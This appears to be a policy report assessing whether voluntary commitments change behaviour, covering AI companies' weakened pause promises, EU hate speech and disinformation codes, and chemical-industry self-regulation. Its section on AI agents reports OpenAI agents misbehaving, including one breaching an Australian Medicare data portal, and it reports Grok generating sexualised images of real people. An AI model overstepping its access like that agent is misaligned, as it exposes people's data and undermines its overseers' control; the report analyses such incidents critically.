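A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger limit. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

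In 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. The argument for the clause is that OpenAI's restrictions prevent less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure themselves against their rivals, they can all weaken their standards together. One careless release could give every other company a reason to relax its safeguards without breaking its own policy.

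Anthropic made the most prominent change. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's policy, from 2023, committed it to pause developing and releasing models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before those models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped that commitment. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's detailed safety goals are now "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

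Anthropic (2026) argued that the danger levels had proved much harder to measure than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

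Anthropic also said that the US government had moved slowly on safety and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The levels are hard to measure, which is a good reason to improve the tests but does not by itself require a company to drop its promise to pause. The argument about acting alone is more important. Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that a single company might not be able to implement the later safeguards, and hoped that governments would help by the time it needed them. A promise to pause matters most when a company cannot meet its own requirements. Anthropic removed the promise before reaching the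 levels at which it expected that to happen, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would easily comply, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Changing the policy openly is more honest, and Anthropic publishes each version with a log of changes, so critics can see exactly what it removed. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agrees that the company was right to admit its situation, but argues that going back on a promise does harm even when there is a strong reason for it. People who relied on the old promise have less reason to rely on the new one.

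The new policy adds some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside reviewers must examine it in some circumstances. The company also publishes a list of safety goals and its own assessment of its progress. By April 2026 it had achieved two of them, which were to launch ambitious research projects on security and to write an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Meeting these two goals does not show that any model became safer.

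Stuart Russell, one of the experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute, wrote that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than Anthropic's policy, which since April 2026 has included a statement that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. But any company is free to pause, and Anthropic's old policy had required it to do so.

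### What the grades reward

These assessments mainly grade what companies disclose and which steps they say they take. The Future of Life Institute goes further than the others, because four of its 37 indicators are scores on safety benchmarks and another covers serious incidents. But it warns that its benchmarks probably understate real-world harm, and says it has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

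A company can rewrite its policy with very little effect on its rating. The institute's panel asked Anthropic to reverse its retreat on pausing, but Anthropic kept first place and its C+ from the previous edition, partly because of its relatively strong transparency.

A company can also get high marks for a process it carried out badly. The study by Wang and colleagues, which excluded news reports, gave OpenAI full marks for testing its models with simulated attacks. Transformer recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in one week in 2024. A whistleblower told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process," and said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

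An outside auditor with access to internal records could discover a rushed test, but would not necessarily judge its result. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues graded promised an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under those terms, a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had run every required test on time without saying whether the model was safe to release.

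## Do these instruments change what platforms and AI products do?

A company can keep a promise by doing what it would have done anyway. To show that a code or commitment changed what companies do, a researcher needs measurements from before and after it took effect, a comparison group it did not cover, and a way to rule out other causes.

From January 2018, Germany's NetzDG law allowed fines of up to €50 million for large social media platforms that failed to remove hateful posts promptly. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) collected tweets containing the word "refugee" and used software to score how offensive each one was. They compared the users whose tweets had been most toxic before the law with everyone else, because stricter moderation should affect the first group more. After the law took effect, the toxicity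 of that group's tweets fell by 19%. Part of the fall is due to deletion, because the researchers could collect only tweets that were still online.

The researchers also studied violence against refugees. Before the law, attacks had followed similar trends in towns with many and with few Facebook followers of the far-right party AfD. Afterwards, attacks fell slightly more in the towns with many followers, by an extra 1% for each standard deviation (a measure of spread) in followers per person. In a second comparison, with 21 other countries, they estimated that the law led to about 250 fewer hate crimes a year in Germany. The refugee crisis was easing in the same period, but the researchers checked and found this unlikely to explain the result.

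The evidence on voluntary codes is weaker, and it is weakest for AI products.

### Seven tests of the EU hate speech code

In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a code of conduct with the European Commission. They promised to review most reports of hate speech within 24 hours and to remove posts that broke the rules. The Commission had tested their compliance seven times by 2022, which is unusual for a voluntary code.

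Michalon (2025) explains the method in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*. For about six weeks, civil society groups reported posts they considered illegal under national law, first as ordinary users and then, if the company ignored the report, through a channel reserved for trusted organisations. They recorded the company's responses and passed the data to the Commission. Twelve organisations took part in the first test and 36 in the seventh.

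| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |
| 2026, with a new method | 57.7% | 60.6% |

The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Conduct on Hate Speech on line* (2019) credits the code with contributing to "quick progress" between 2016 and 2019, but the Commission had little basis for judging how much the code contributed. It ran its first test months after the companies signed, so it had no measurement from before the code. It also had no comparison group, because the code soon covered platforms with 96% of the relevant EU market.

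Germany's NetzDG could also explain the rise, since it took effect partway through and threatened some of the same companies with large fines. By 2019 Facebook had about 15,000 people reviewing content, and Google had more than 10,000. The companies might have hired them because of the code, the NetzDG or bad publicity, and the test results don't show how much each mattered.

The companies' results got worse after 2020. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021) reports that they reviewed fewer posts on time and removed fewer than in 2020, although Instagram and Twitter removed more. The Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) reports that only TikTok had become faster since the previous year. The companies' main promise was the same in 2022 as in 2020, so the promise alone was not enough to keep performance high.

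None of the companies had broken that promise, since even Twitter, the slowest in 2022, reviewed 54.3% of reports within a day. The promise covered only "the majority" of reports, so a company could go from 90% to 51% and still comply.

### How companies behaved between tests

The companies also had some warning of the tests. The Commission gave them a rough period but not the exact dates, and the civil society groups believed the companies could spot a test from the sudden change in reports. "No one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" during the test, one participant told Michalon. A Commission official conceded the companies probably knew, but doubted that this changed how they handled hate speech.

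Several groups checked this by running their own tests at other times. In one project, platforms removed more reported posts within 24 hours during the official tests than outside them, with few exceptions. The groups that ran another unofficial test in 2021 found that the companies did "mostly worse" on every indicator. The Commission had also said that comparable evaluations at different times showed "divergences in performance", according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal #HateSpeech online* (2020).

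Results also varied between countries. In one unofficial test, platforms assessed 98% of the posts reported in Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% of those reported in Romania. The samples were small (48 posts in Estonia, 122 in Slovakia and 100 in Romania), but chance cannot explain a gap that large.

From 2023, 22 organisations monitored the platforms continuously, so companies could no longer prepare for a few weeks of testing. Michalon reports that most companies fell well short of their commitments in 2023–24, with 1,700 to 7,200 cases per platform. *Fact sheet No. 10* from INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate, gives a total of 19,486 cases. It notes that Facebook and Instagram responded better in the last period, which overlapped with a separate test.

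These comparisons suggest that testing changed how the companies behaved, at least during the tests. They do not show how the companies would have behaved without a code.

Removal rates also depended on who reported the post. In 2022 the rate was 25.4 percentage points higher for posts reported through trusted channels than for those reported by ordinary users, up from a gap of 13.5 points the year before. An average over both channels therefore overstates the removal rate for posts reported by ordinary users.

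### Why removals do not show what users see

Suppose a platform carries 1,000 hateful posts, users report 50 of them, and the platform removes 35. Its removal rate is 70%, and 965 posts stay up. If users report 200 of 1,000 the next year and the platform removes 100, the removal rate falls to 50%, even though the platform has done slightly better by leaving only 900 posts up. The Commission warns that its figures do not show how common hate speech is.

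Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tracked hateful posts whether or not anyone had reported them. They sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from all 375 million public tweets posted on a single day in September 2022. Three people labelled each tweet using Twitter's definition of hate speech. Five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online.

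About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. In the Commission's test that spring, Twitter had removed 45.4% of the posts reported to it. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Commission's testers looked for illegal posts in the EU and the researchers looked for breaches of Twitter's rules worldwide. But the testers sent Twitter only 1,097 reports in six weeks, while the researchers estimate that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets a day in those eight languages.

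Even the 20% that disappeared overstates the moderation, because tweets also disappear for other reasons, such as users deleting them, and harmless tweets disappeared almost as often. After adjusting for other differences between tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful ones were at most about three percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 for adult content. Scams may be easier to recognise, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a code on hate speech had made removing it a priority.

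Twitter changed owners during those five months, but the researchers attribute most of the result to the old management. Its moderators stayed for about a month and did not promptly remove even the most obvious violent hate.

Tonneau and colleagues also found that Twitter removed hateful tweets in German no more often than in other languages, although the NetzDG was in force. This need not contradict Jiménez Durán and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. A law can discourage people from posting hate without raising the share of hateful posts that a platform removes, and the effect of 2018 may have faded by 2022. Another reason, Tonneau and colleagues suggest, is that the German authorities had issued fines for poor reporting and procedures rather than for leaving posts up.

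The company could have afforded better moderation. The researchers simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people check the most suspicious ones. They estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in German would have cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum NetzDG fine. With the number of moderators the company had reported, the same system would have prevented only about a quarter of exposure on average across six languages.

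The code's 24-hour review period starts only when somebody reports a post. If a post has been up for three weeks before the first report and the company then reviews it in an hour, the company gets full credit, even though most of the post's audience has already seen it.

*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead measured the time from posting to removal, using records that five platforms filed in an EU database in 2024. It describes each platform's speed by τ, the average time an illegal post stays up. The share still online after a time t is e^(−t/τ). If τ is 14 days, 93% of the posts are still up after one day and 61% after a week. If τ is six hours, fewer than 2% are still up after one day.

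The researchers put such delays into a simulation of about 10,000 connected accounts. Removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw illegal posts, but removal after more than a couple of weeks, as was typical on most of the platforms, made almost no difference. These delays may not be typical of all moderation, because the study covers only content that platforms classified as illegal, which is less than 1% of the content they act on. They classify the rest as breaches of their own rules.

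Meta publishes estimates of how common content that breaks its rules is on its services. Its *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* states that the company had not seen "any meaningful impact" on these estimates from its January 2025 changes to policy and enforcement. But a company that measures violations of its own rules can keep the number flat by narrowing the rules, and users may then see more of what the old rules banned.

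According to Euronews (2026), an independent appeals body reviewed 1,400 of platforms' decisions to leave up posts that people had reported as hate speech, and overturned 70% of them. People appeal against the decisions they think are wrong, so the platforms' overall error rate is probably much lower than 70%.

### The revised code and its two targets

In January 2025 the European Commission brought the revised hate speech code under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law for online platforms. Independent auditors now check each year whether the largest platforms follow the code. Signatories agreed to make their "best efforts" to review at least two thirds of test reports within 24 hours (European Commission, 2025).

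The first test under the revised code ran in November and December 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) says 41 organisations sent 3,356 reports, and platforms reviewed 57.7% of them within a day. On average, the platforms missed the two-thirds target. Yet the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) says they kept their commitment, because it interprets that commitment as reviewing at least half of reports in that time. The Commission also says the new results are not comparable with earlier ones, so nobody can tell whether the revision stopped the decline.

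The results for individual companies depend on who does the counting. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 2,000 of the cases. By its count, Instagram reviewed 82% within a day, TikTok 77%, Facebook 72%, X 55% and YouTube 20%, which is far below either target.

Every platform except X argued that a significant share of the reports were disputed or mistaken, and the Commission found that many of the errors came from using the wrong reporting channel. TikTok received 362 reports, of which only 241 counted as valid. Of those, it reviewed about 90% within a day, well above INACH's figure of 77%. Some of these exclusions are fair, but a user who gets no response after choosing the wrong form still hasn't been helped.

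INACH considers the results much better than the previous year's, but not every figure improved. INACH's *2024 Monitoring Report* (2024) found that Facebook removed 71.7% of posts reported through trusted channels. That rate fell to 35.5% in late 2025. Organisations often use those channels to re-report posts that a platform has already decided to keep, so a harder set of posts could explain part of the drop.

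A fast review may also achieve little. The Slovak group digiQ found that TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess illegal posts that ordinary users reported, but left nearly 80% of the content up. Facebook took a median of 41 days. TikTok would do very well on the code's measure of speed. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* adds that platforms removed more than 85% of the illegal content that expert organisations reported through special channels.

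### The disinformation code

The EU's code on disinformation has a better measure. In 2022, platforms, advertisers and fact-checkers agreed with the Commission on the current commitments, which include cutting off advertising money for disinformation, working with fact-checkers and giving researchers access to data. The Commission also wanted "structural indicators", which track the state of disinformation across each platform instead of the steps a company takes. The main one is prevalence, the share of what users see that is false or misleading.

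Companies could leave the code, and some that stayed did less than they had promised. Table.Media's *Against illegal hate speech* (2025) noted that by January 2025 X had left but still belonged to the hate speech code. In early 2025 several large platforms cut back fact-checking, staff or support for research. They did so shortly before July 2025, when the code became part of the DSA's audit system and auditors could start checking their efforts.

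Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports on the indicators for six platforms. In October 2025, the fact-checking organisation and its partners collected about 3.3 million posts from France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain on health, climate change, migration, national politics and Russia's war against Ukraine. They then sampled 500 posts per platform in each country, with each post's chance of selection proportional to its views, and professional fact-checkers judged each one.

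| Platform | False or misleading, spring 2025 | False or misleading, October 2025 | 95% confidence interval, October | AI-generated share of false or misleading posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | About 20% | 25% | 22.6–27.5% | 24% |
| Facebook | Similar to October | 15% | 13.2–16.8% | 7% |
| YouTube | About 8.5% | 12% | 10.6–13.9% | 19% |
| X | Similar to October | 11% | 9.0–12.2% | 4.4% |
| Instagram | Similar to October | 8% | 6.5–9.2% | 2.6% |
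| LinkedIn | Lowest of the six | 1% | 0.5–1.5% | None found |

The figures cover posts on subjects that attract false claims, and the team chose half of its search terms because they often appear in misleading posts, so the figures do not mean that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false. Fact-checkers also counted honest mistakes along with the deliberate deception that the code targets, because they cannot tell whether someone meant to deceive.

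The two measurements were taken before and after the code gained legal weight in July 2025, so they allow a rough test of that change. X was outside the code and can serve as the comparison. The prevalence of disinformation rose on TikTok and YouTube, which the code covered, and stayed about the same on X. These results don't suggest that the new legal status reduced disinformation. But three months is a short time, the news changes from season to season, and X differs from the other platforms in many ways besides the code.

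Researchers can test the advertising promise more directly, by comparing accounts on the same platform. On YouTube, 81% of eligible channels that repeatedly spread falsehoods appeared to earn money, compared with 90% of reliable ones. On Facebook, the figures were 22% and 51%. Facebook seems to distinguish between the two groups much more than YouTube does, though its policies against disinformation may not be the only reason. The other four platforms disclosed too little for anyone to check.

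The researchers tested the promise about data access by requesting a random sample of public posts from all six platforms in December 2024 and again in October 2025. Only LinkedIn supplied it. TikTok and YouTube let the researchers collect data through the platforms' technical interfaces, which took more work. All six had a legal duty under the DSA to give researchers access, in addition to any promise in the code.

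### Labels on AI-generated content

Wang and colleagues gave AI companies their highest scores for marking AI-made images and sound, but based those scores on the companies' own documents. For a mark to help users, the image generator has to add it, it has to survive editing and uploading, and the platform has to detect it and show a label.

Science Feedback's fact-checkers found that only 16.5% of the false or misleading AI-generated posts they identified had a visible label. That is roughly 33 posts out of 200, calculated from the published percentages, so the figure could easily be several points too high or too low.

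Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* breaks the figure down into 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These add up to almost exactly the total, so each is probably the platform's labelled posts as a share of AI-generated posts across all platforms, not its own labelling rate. If so, TikTok labelled very roughly a quarter of its own AI-generated falsehoods, and YouTube about one in 25.

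The sample contains only misleading posts, and the people who make them have a reason to remove marks or use a generator that adds none. Platforms may label harmless AI pictures much more often. But labels matter most on deceptive posts, such as the videos the fact-checkers found of invented doctors giving false medical advice.

The low rate doesn't show which company failed, since a label could be missing because the generator never added a mark or because the platform ignored one. It also doesn't show that commitments on marking had no effect, because nobody made the same measurement before companies adopted them.

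### Grok's sexualised images

xAI's policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but it did not stop Grok from producing millions of sexualised images, starting in late December 2025.

xAI and X tightened the safeguards in January 2026, after the images had caused a scandal. They had made no new promise that could explain the timing. The Canadian privacy commissioner's findings, the lawsuits by two US attorneys general and the EU's ban on such AI systems all came later. The companies may still have acted because they expected legal trouble. Publicity makes legal trouble more likely, so the order of events cannot show which of the two they feared more.

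The companies' response to the Canadian commissioner better illustrates the limits of persuasion. They accepted the recommendations that let them keep the image tool and rejected the recommendation to suspend it.

The effect of the January changes is also unclear. Grok failed less often in Reuters' second round of tests than in the first, but with so few prompts the difference could be due to chance. Reuters ran both rounds after the new curbs, and no one had tried the same prompts in December. The rival chatbots' refusals show that xAI could have built stricter safeguards, but they don't show what led its rivals to build them.

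### AI agents that misbehaved

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most of the cases dated from May or June. OpenAI had already made the White House commitments of 2023 and signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and neither prevented these incidents.

The count of 19 incidents is weak evidence about whether those promises reduced the harm. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tasks its agents carried out, how many other incidents it missed or did not disclose, or how many there would have been without the promises. The count also rises when a company looks harder for incidents or discloses more of them.

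It is easier to judge how soon a company tells the people affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, at least two months later, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which Information Age published in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

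The EU's code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches to the AI Office, but Australia's voluntary guidance sets none. Part of the delay may be the time OpenAI took to discover the breach, which a reporting deadline would not have shortened.

Most of the 19 cases also happened before OpenAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, so they are not evidence against it. They could serve as a baseline for judging the accord, but only if OpenAI keeps counting incidents the same way and publishes how much work its agents do.

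### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). The delay is a real change in what the company does, and it gives competitors time to catch up.

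The change is harder to credit to a commitment. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The company seems to have chosen the delay freely, so the case shows that an AI company can slow down without a binding promise, but not that a promise would make a company slow down against its wishes.

The effect on the world may also be much smaller than the effect on Anthropic. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay in December in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*. Its median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, about 6% of the six-week delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and other companies have not stopped training.

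That estimate is a forecast from a model, and nobody can check it against what would have happened if Anthropic had not waited. It also covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal or easier to control, the delay could reduce the danger by more than the estimated two or three days suggest.

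## What happened when other industries regulated themselves?

In the US chemical industry, researchers can compare companies that joined a voluntary programme with companies that did not. Since 1987 US law has required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Around 1990 the chemical industry and the US government each launched a voluntary programme to cut these releases.

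### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it.

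The codes told companies what to do but set no limits on pollution. One code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

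King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Because members were mostly large companies, which emit more in total even when they are well run, they compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

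Companies that polluted more than expected for their size and sector were more likely to be members. In the simpler of two analyses, members also improved more slowly than non-members. In the second, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference was not statistically significant. But that analysis could estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. King and Lenox cautiously conclude that the programme did not speed up its members' progress.

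The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. A trade association could truthfully have presented this as the record of an industry with a code of conduct. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members improved faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme did some good, but that good would make it look worse in a comparison of members with non-members.

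In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied 3,278 plants over a longer period, 1988 to 2001, and found a worse result. Plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants whose owners did not. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of the average decline.

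The programme's effect is hard to measure because companies choose whether to join. Companies with old, dirty plants might join because they need help, which would make the programme look harmful even if it was useful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. An earlier version of their study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would also make its Louisiana plant a member without directly changing that plant's emissions. The method fails if Dow learns a cleaner process in New Jersey and then uses it in Louisiana. The researchers ran statistical checks for this problem, but such checks cannot rule it out completely.

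King and Lenox had proposed an explanation for why joining a safety programme would make a company pollute more before this result appeared. In their account, membership works as a kind of insurance, because a company accused of negligence can reply that it follows the industry's accepted practice. With less to fear from critics, the company may put less effort into cutting pollution. Neither study tested that explanation directly.

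The programme did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69%. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66, but even that implies savings of $180 million a year.

Companies in the programme seem to have had both fewer accidents and more pollution. One possible reason is that an explosion makes the news and embarrasses every chemical company, while few people notice a plant that emits a little more than it should. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident did more damage to other firms after a major industry crisis, and less after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. Companies therefore had a shared interest in the programme's reputation, which depended more on avoiding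 disasters than on cutting routine emissions.

### Adding outside auditors

The industry changed the programme in 2002. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the industry responded to King and Lenox's research by pointing out that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and introduced outside verification of a new security programme. From 2005 the industry required independent auditors to certify every member.

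Two studies found no clear benefit from adding third-party certification, even though critics had blamed the lack of outside checks. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions at 821 plants before and after the change, using plants outside the programme as the comparison group, and found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, especially the one on accidents, which are rare.

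A likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems. They checked whether a company had a procedure for setting and reviewing its environmental goals, but the company chose the goals. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* describes the same limit in Canada's version of Responsible Care, whose audits checked whether a plant had every part of the system in place but did not assess its environmental performance.

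The programme still exists. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output by 14%. It gives no figures for non-members, so a reader cannot tell whether members did better or worse than the rest of the industry.

### The 33/50 programme

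In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used its 33/50 programme to ask companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, measured from 1988. A company could join by pledging any reduction it liked, or without committing to a specific amount, and it faced no penalty for missing its pledge or dropping out. The EPA sent each company that joined a certificate and printed its name in a report.

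About 1,300 companies joined the programme, 13% of those eligible. By 1995 releases had fallen by 55%, and the country had reached the 50% target a year early. The EPA and many others have cited the programme as proof that voluntary methods work.

The table below uses the totals in the EPA's final report, EPA (1999), to show how much of the 55% the programme could have caused. It follows Harrison's method of subtracting, step by step, whatever has another explanation.

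| | Million pounds | Share of 1988 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Total reduction, 1988 to 1995 | 824 | 55% |
| Reduction before the programme began (1988 to 1990) | 231 | 15% |
| Reduction by companies that never joined (1990 to 1995) | 187 | 13% |
| Reduction by participants (1990 to 1995) | 406 | 27% |
| What participants would have cut at the non-participants' rate | 266 | 18% |
| Extra reduction by participants | 139 | 9% |

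Participants cut their releases by 55% between 1990 and 1995, and non-participants cut theirs by 36%. Only the difference can count as evidence for the programme, and it equals about a sixth of the headline reduction, or 11% of releases in 1990, just before the programme began. Halfway through the programme, GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, had already found that about 40% of the reductions up to 1992 came before the programme started and another 26% came from companies outside it.

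Pledges measured from 1988 were also easier to keep than they looked. The companies whose pledges the EPA could add up had promised to cut a total of 370 million pounds. By 1990, before anyone had invited them to pledge, they had already cut 164 million pounds, or 44% of that amount. They went on to beat their combined pledge by more than a third. Canada's similar programme, ARET, let each plant choose any starting year after 1987, so a plant could pick its dirtiest. Harrison reports that participants had made roughly half of the programme's claimed 67% reduction before it began.

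Even the remaining 11% may be too high. Harrison warns that companies already planning to cut their releases had an incentive to sign up and take the credit. Regulation was also tightening. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and an international treaty was already phasing them out. These two account for 27% of the reductions between 1990 and 1995.

The EPA reasonably replied that releases of the 17 chemicals had fallen at almost the same rate as releases of other toxic chemicals before the programme (15% and 14% over two years), but much faster during it (47% and 25%). The treaty explains only part of this change after 1990. But in the year after the programme ended, releases of the targeted chemicals fell by another 11%, while releases of the others hardly changed. That could be a lasting effect of the programme, or it could mean that whatever was reducing those releases had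 little to do with the programme.

Later studies disagree. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined 2,034 plants belonging to 197 companies that had all joined. Plants that had made their own commitment to the EPA did not cut their releases any more than similar plants that had not, and the paper concludes that the reductions happened for other reasons. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) also used plant-level participation records, and found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants.

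The comparison group may explain some of this. If a company joined and then told all its plants to pollute less, the plants with their own commitment would look no better than the rest, and Vidovic and Khanna's method would miss the effect. If companies already inclined to pollute less were more likely to join, a comparison with outsiders could credit the programme with cuts they would have made anyway. The true effect was probably well below the headline figure and could have been zero. Researchers still have not settled the question, even with data that thousands of factories were required to report.

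### Two European promises

In the late 1990s, European car makers voluntarily adopted an outcome standard. They promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of their new cars to a stated number of grams per kilometre within about ten years. The average was calculated from official laboratory tests of each model and sales records. New cars became cleaner, but the industry missed the target, and the EU then passed a law with binding limits.

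It was clear what the car makers had promised and whether they had done it, so the EU could easily say that the voluntary approach had fallen short. The shortfall does not show how much the promise had achieved before then, because fuel prices and taxes also affect which cars people buy.

England's Public Health Responsibility Deal had no such measure. The government invited food, drink and other companies to choose from a list of pledges on topics such as salt and alcohol. Evaluators who read the companies' plans and progress reports judged that many of the actions were already under way or would probably have happened anyway. The 33/50 participants had also received credit for earlier work, but the register showed how much, whereas the evaluators in England had to rely on the companies' own accounts.

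### Volunteering under the threat of a law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves because they expect a more costly law if they don't. The economists Segerson and Miceli modeled this reasoning in 1998. In their model, a company accepts a voluntary target if meeting it costs less than complying with the law it would otherwise expect, allowing for the chance that the law never passes.

Suppose a proposed law would make a company cut 100 tonnes of pollution at a cost of €100,000 a tonne, or €10 million. The company thinks the law has a 40% chance of passing, so doing nothing has an expected cost of €4 million. If it volunteers, it can choose its own methods and cut pollution for €80,000 a tonne. Any voluntary cut of less than 50 tonnes would therefore cost it less than €4 million, and it would gain from offering one as long as the offer stops the law.

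The government can do the same sum. If it waits for parliament, it can expect 40% of 100 tonnes, which is 40 tonnes. A deal anywhere between 40 and 50 tonnes leaves both sides better off than waiting. Whether they settle nearer 40 or 50 depends on who bargains harder.

The strength of the threat matters most. If the company thinks the law has only a 10% chance of passing, the expected cost of doing nothing falls to €1 million, and the most it will offer is 12.5 tonnes. It would volunteer the full 100 tonnes only if it thought the chance was at least 80%. If the threat disappears after the deal, the company no longer has a reason to honor it.

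With many companies, a voluntary programme that holds off a law also protects those that do nothing. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe a model by Dawson and Segerson in which a critical number of companies still cut pollution. Suppose ten companies like the one above face the same threat, and the government will drop its bill if six of them cut 45 tonnes each, at €3.6 million apiece. None of the six wants to pull out, because that would revive a threat worth €4 million to each. The other four also escape the law, without paying anything.

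Surveys support the idea that the threat of law matters. Harrison cites one by the European Commission in which about two thirds of industry respondents named avoiding or postponing regulation as the most important benefit of voluntary environmental agreements. Companies may say this to please a regulator, but Harrison and a colleague also found signs that the threat mattered in Canada's pollution register. Plants that reported throughout cut their releases by 37% between 1993 and 1998, and commentators credited the publicity from the register. More than half of the reduction came from one plant in Quebec, which changed its process after the authorities took legal action. Excluding that plant and the paper industry, which faced new national rules, releases rose by 7%.

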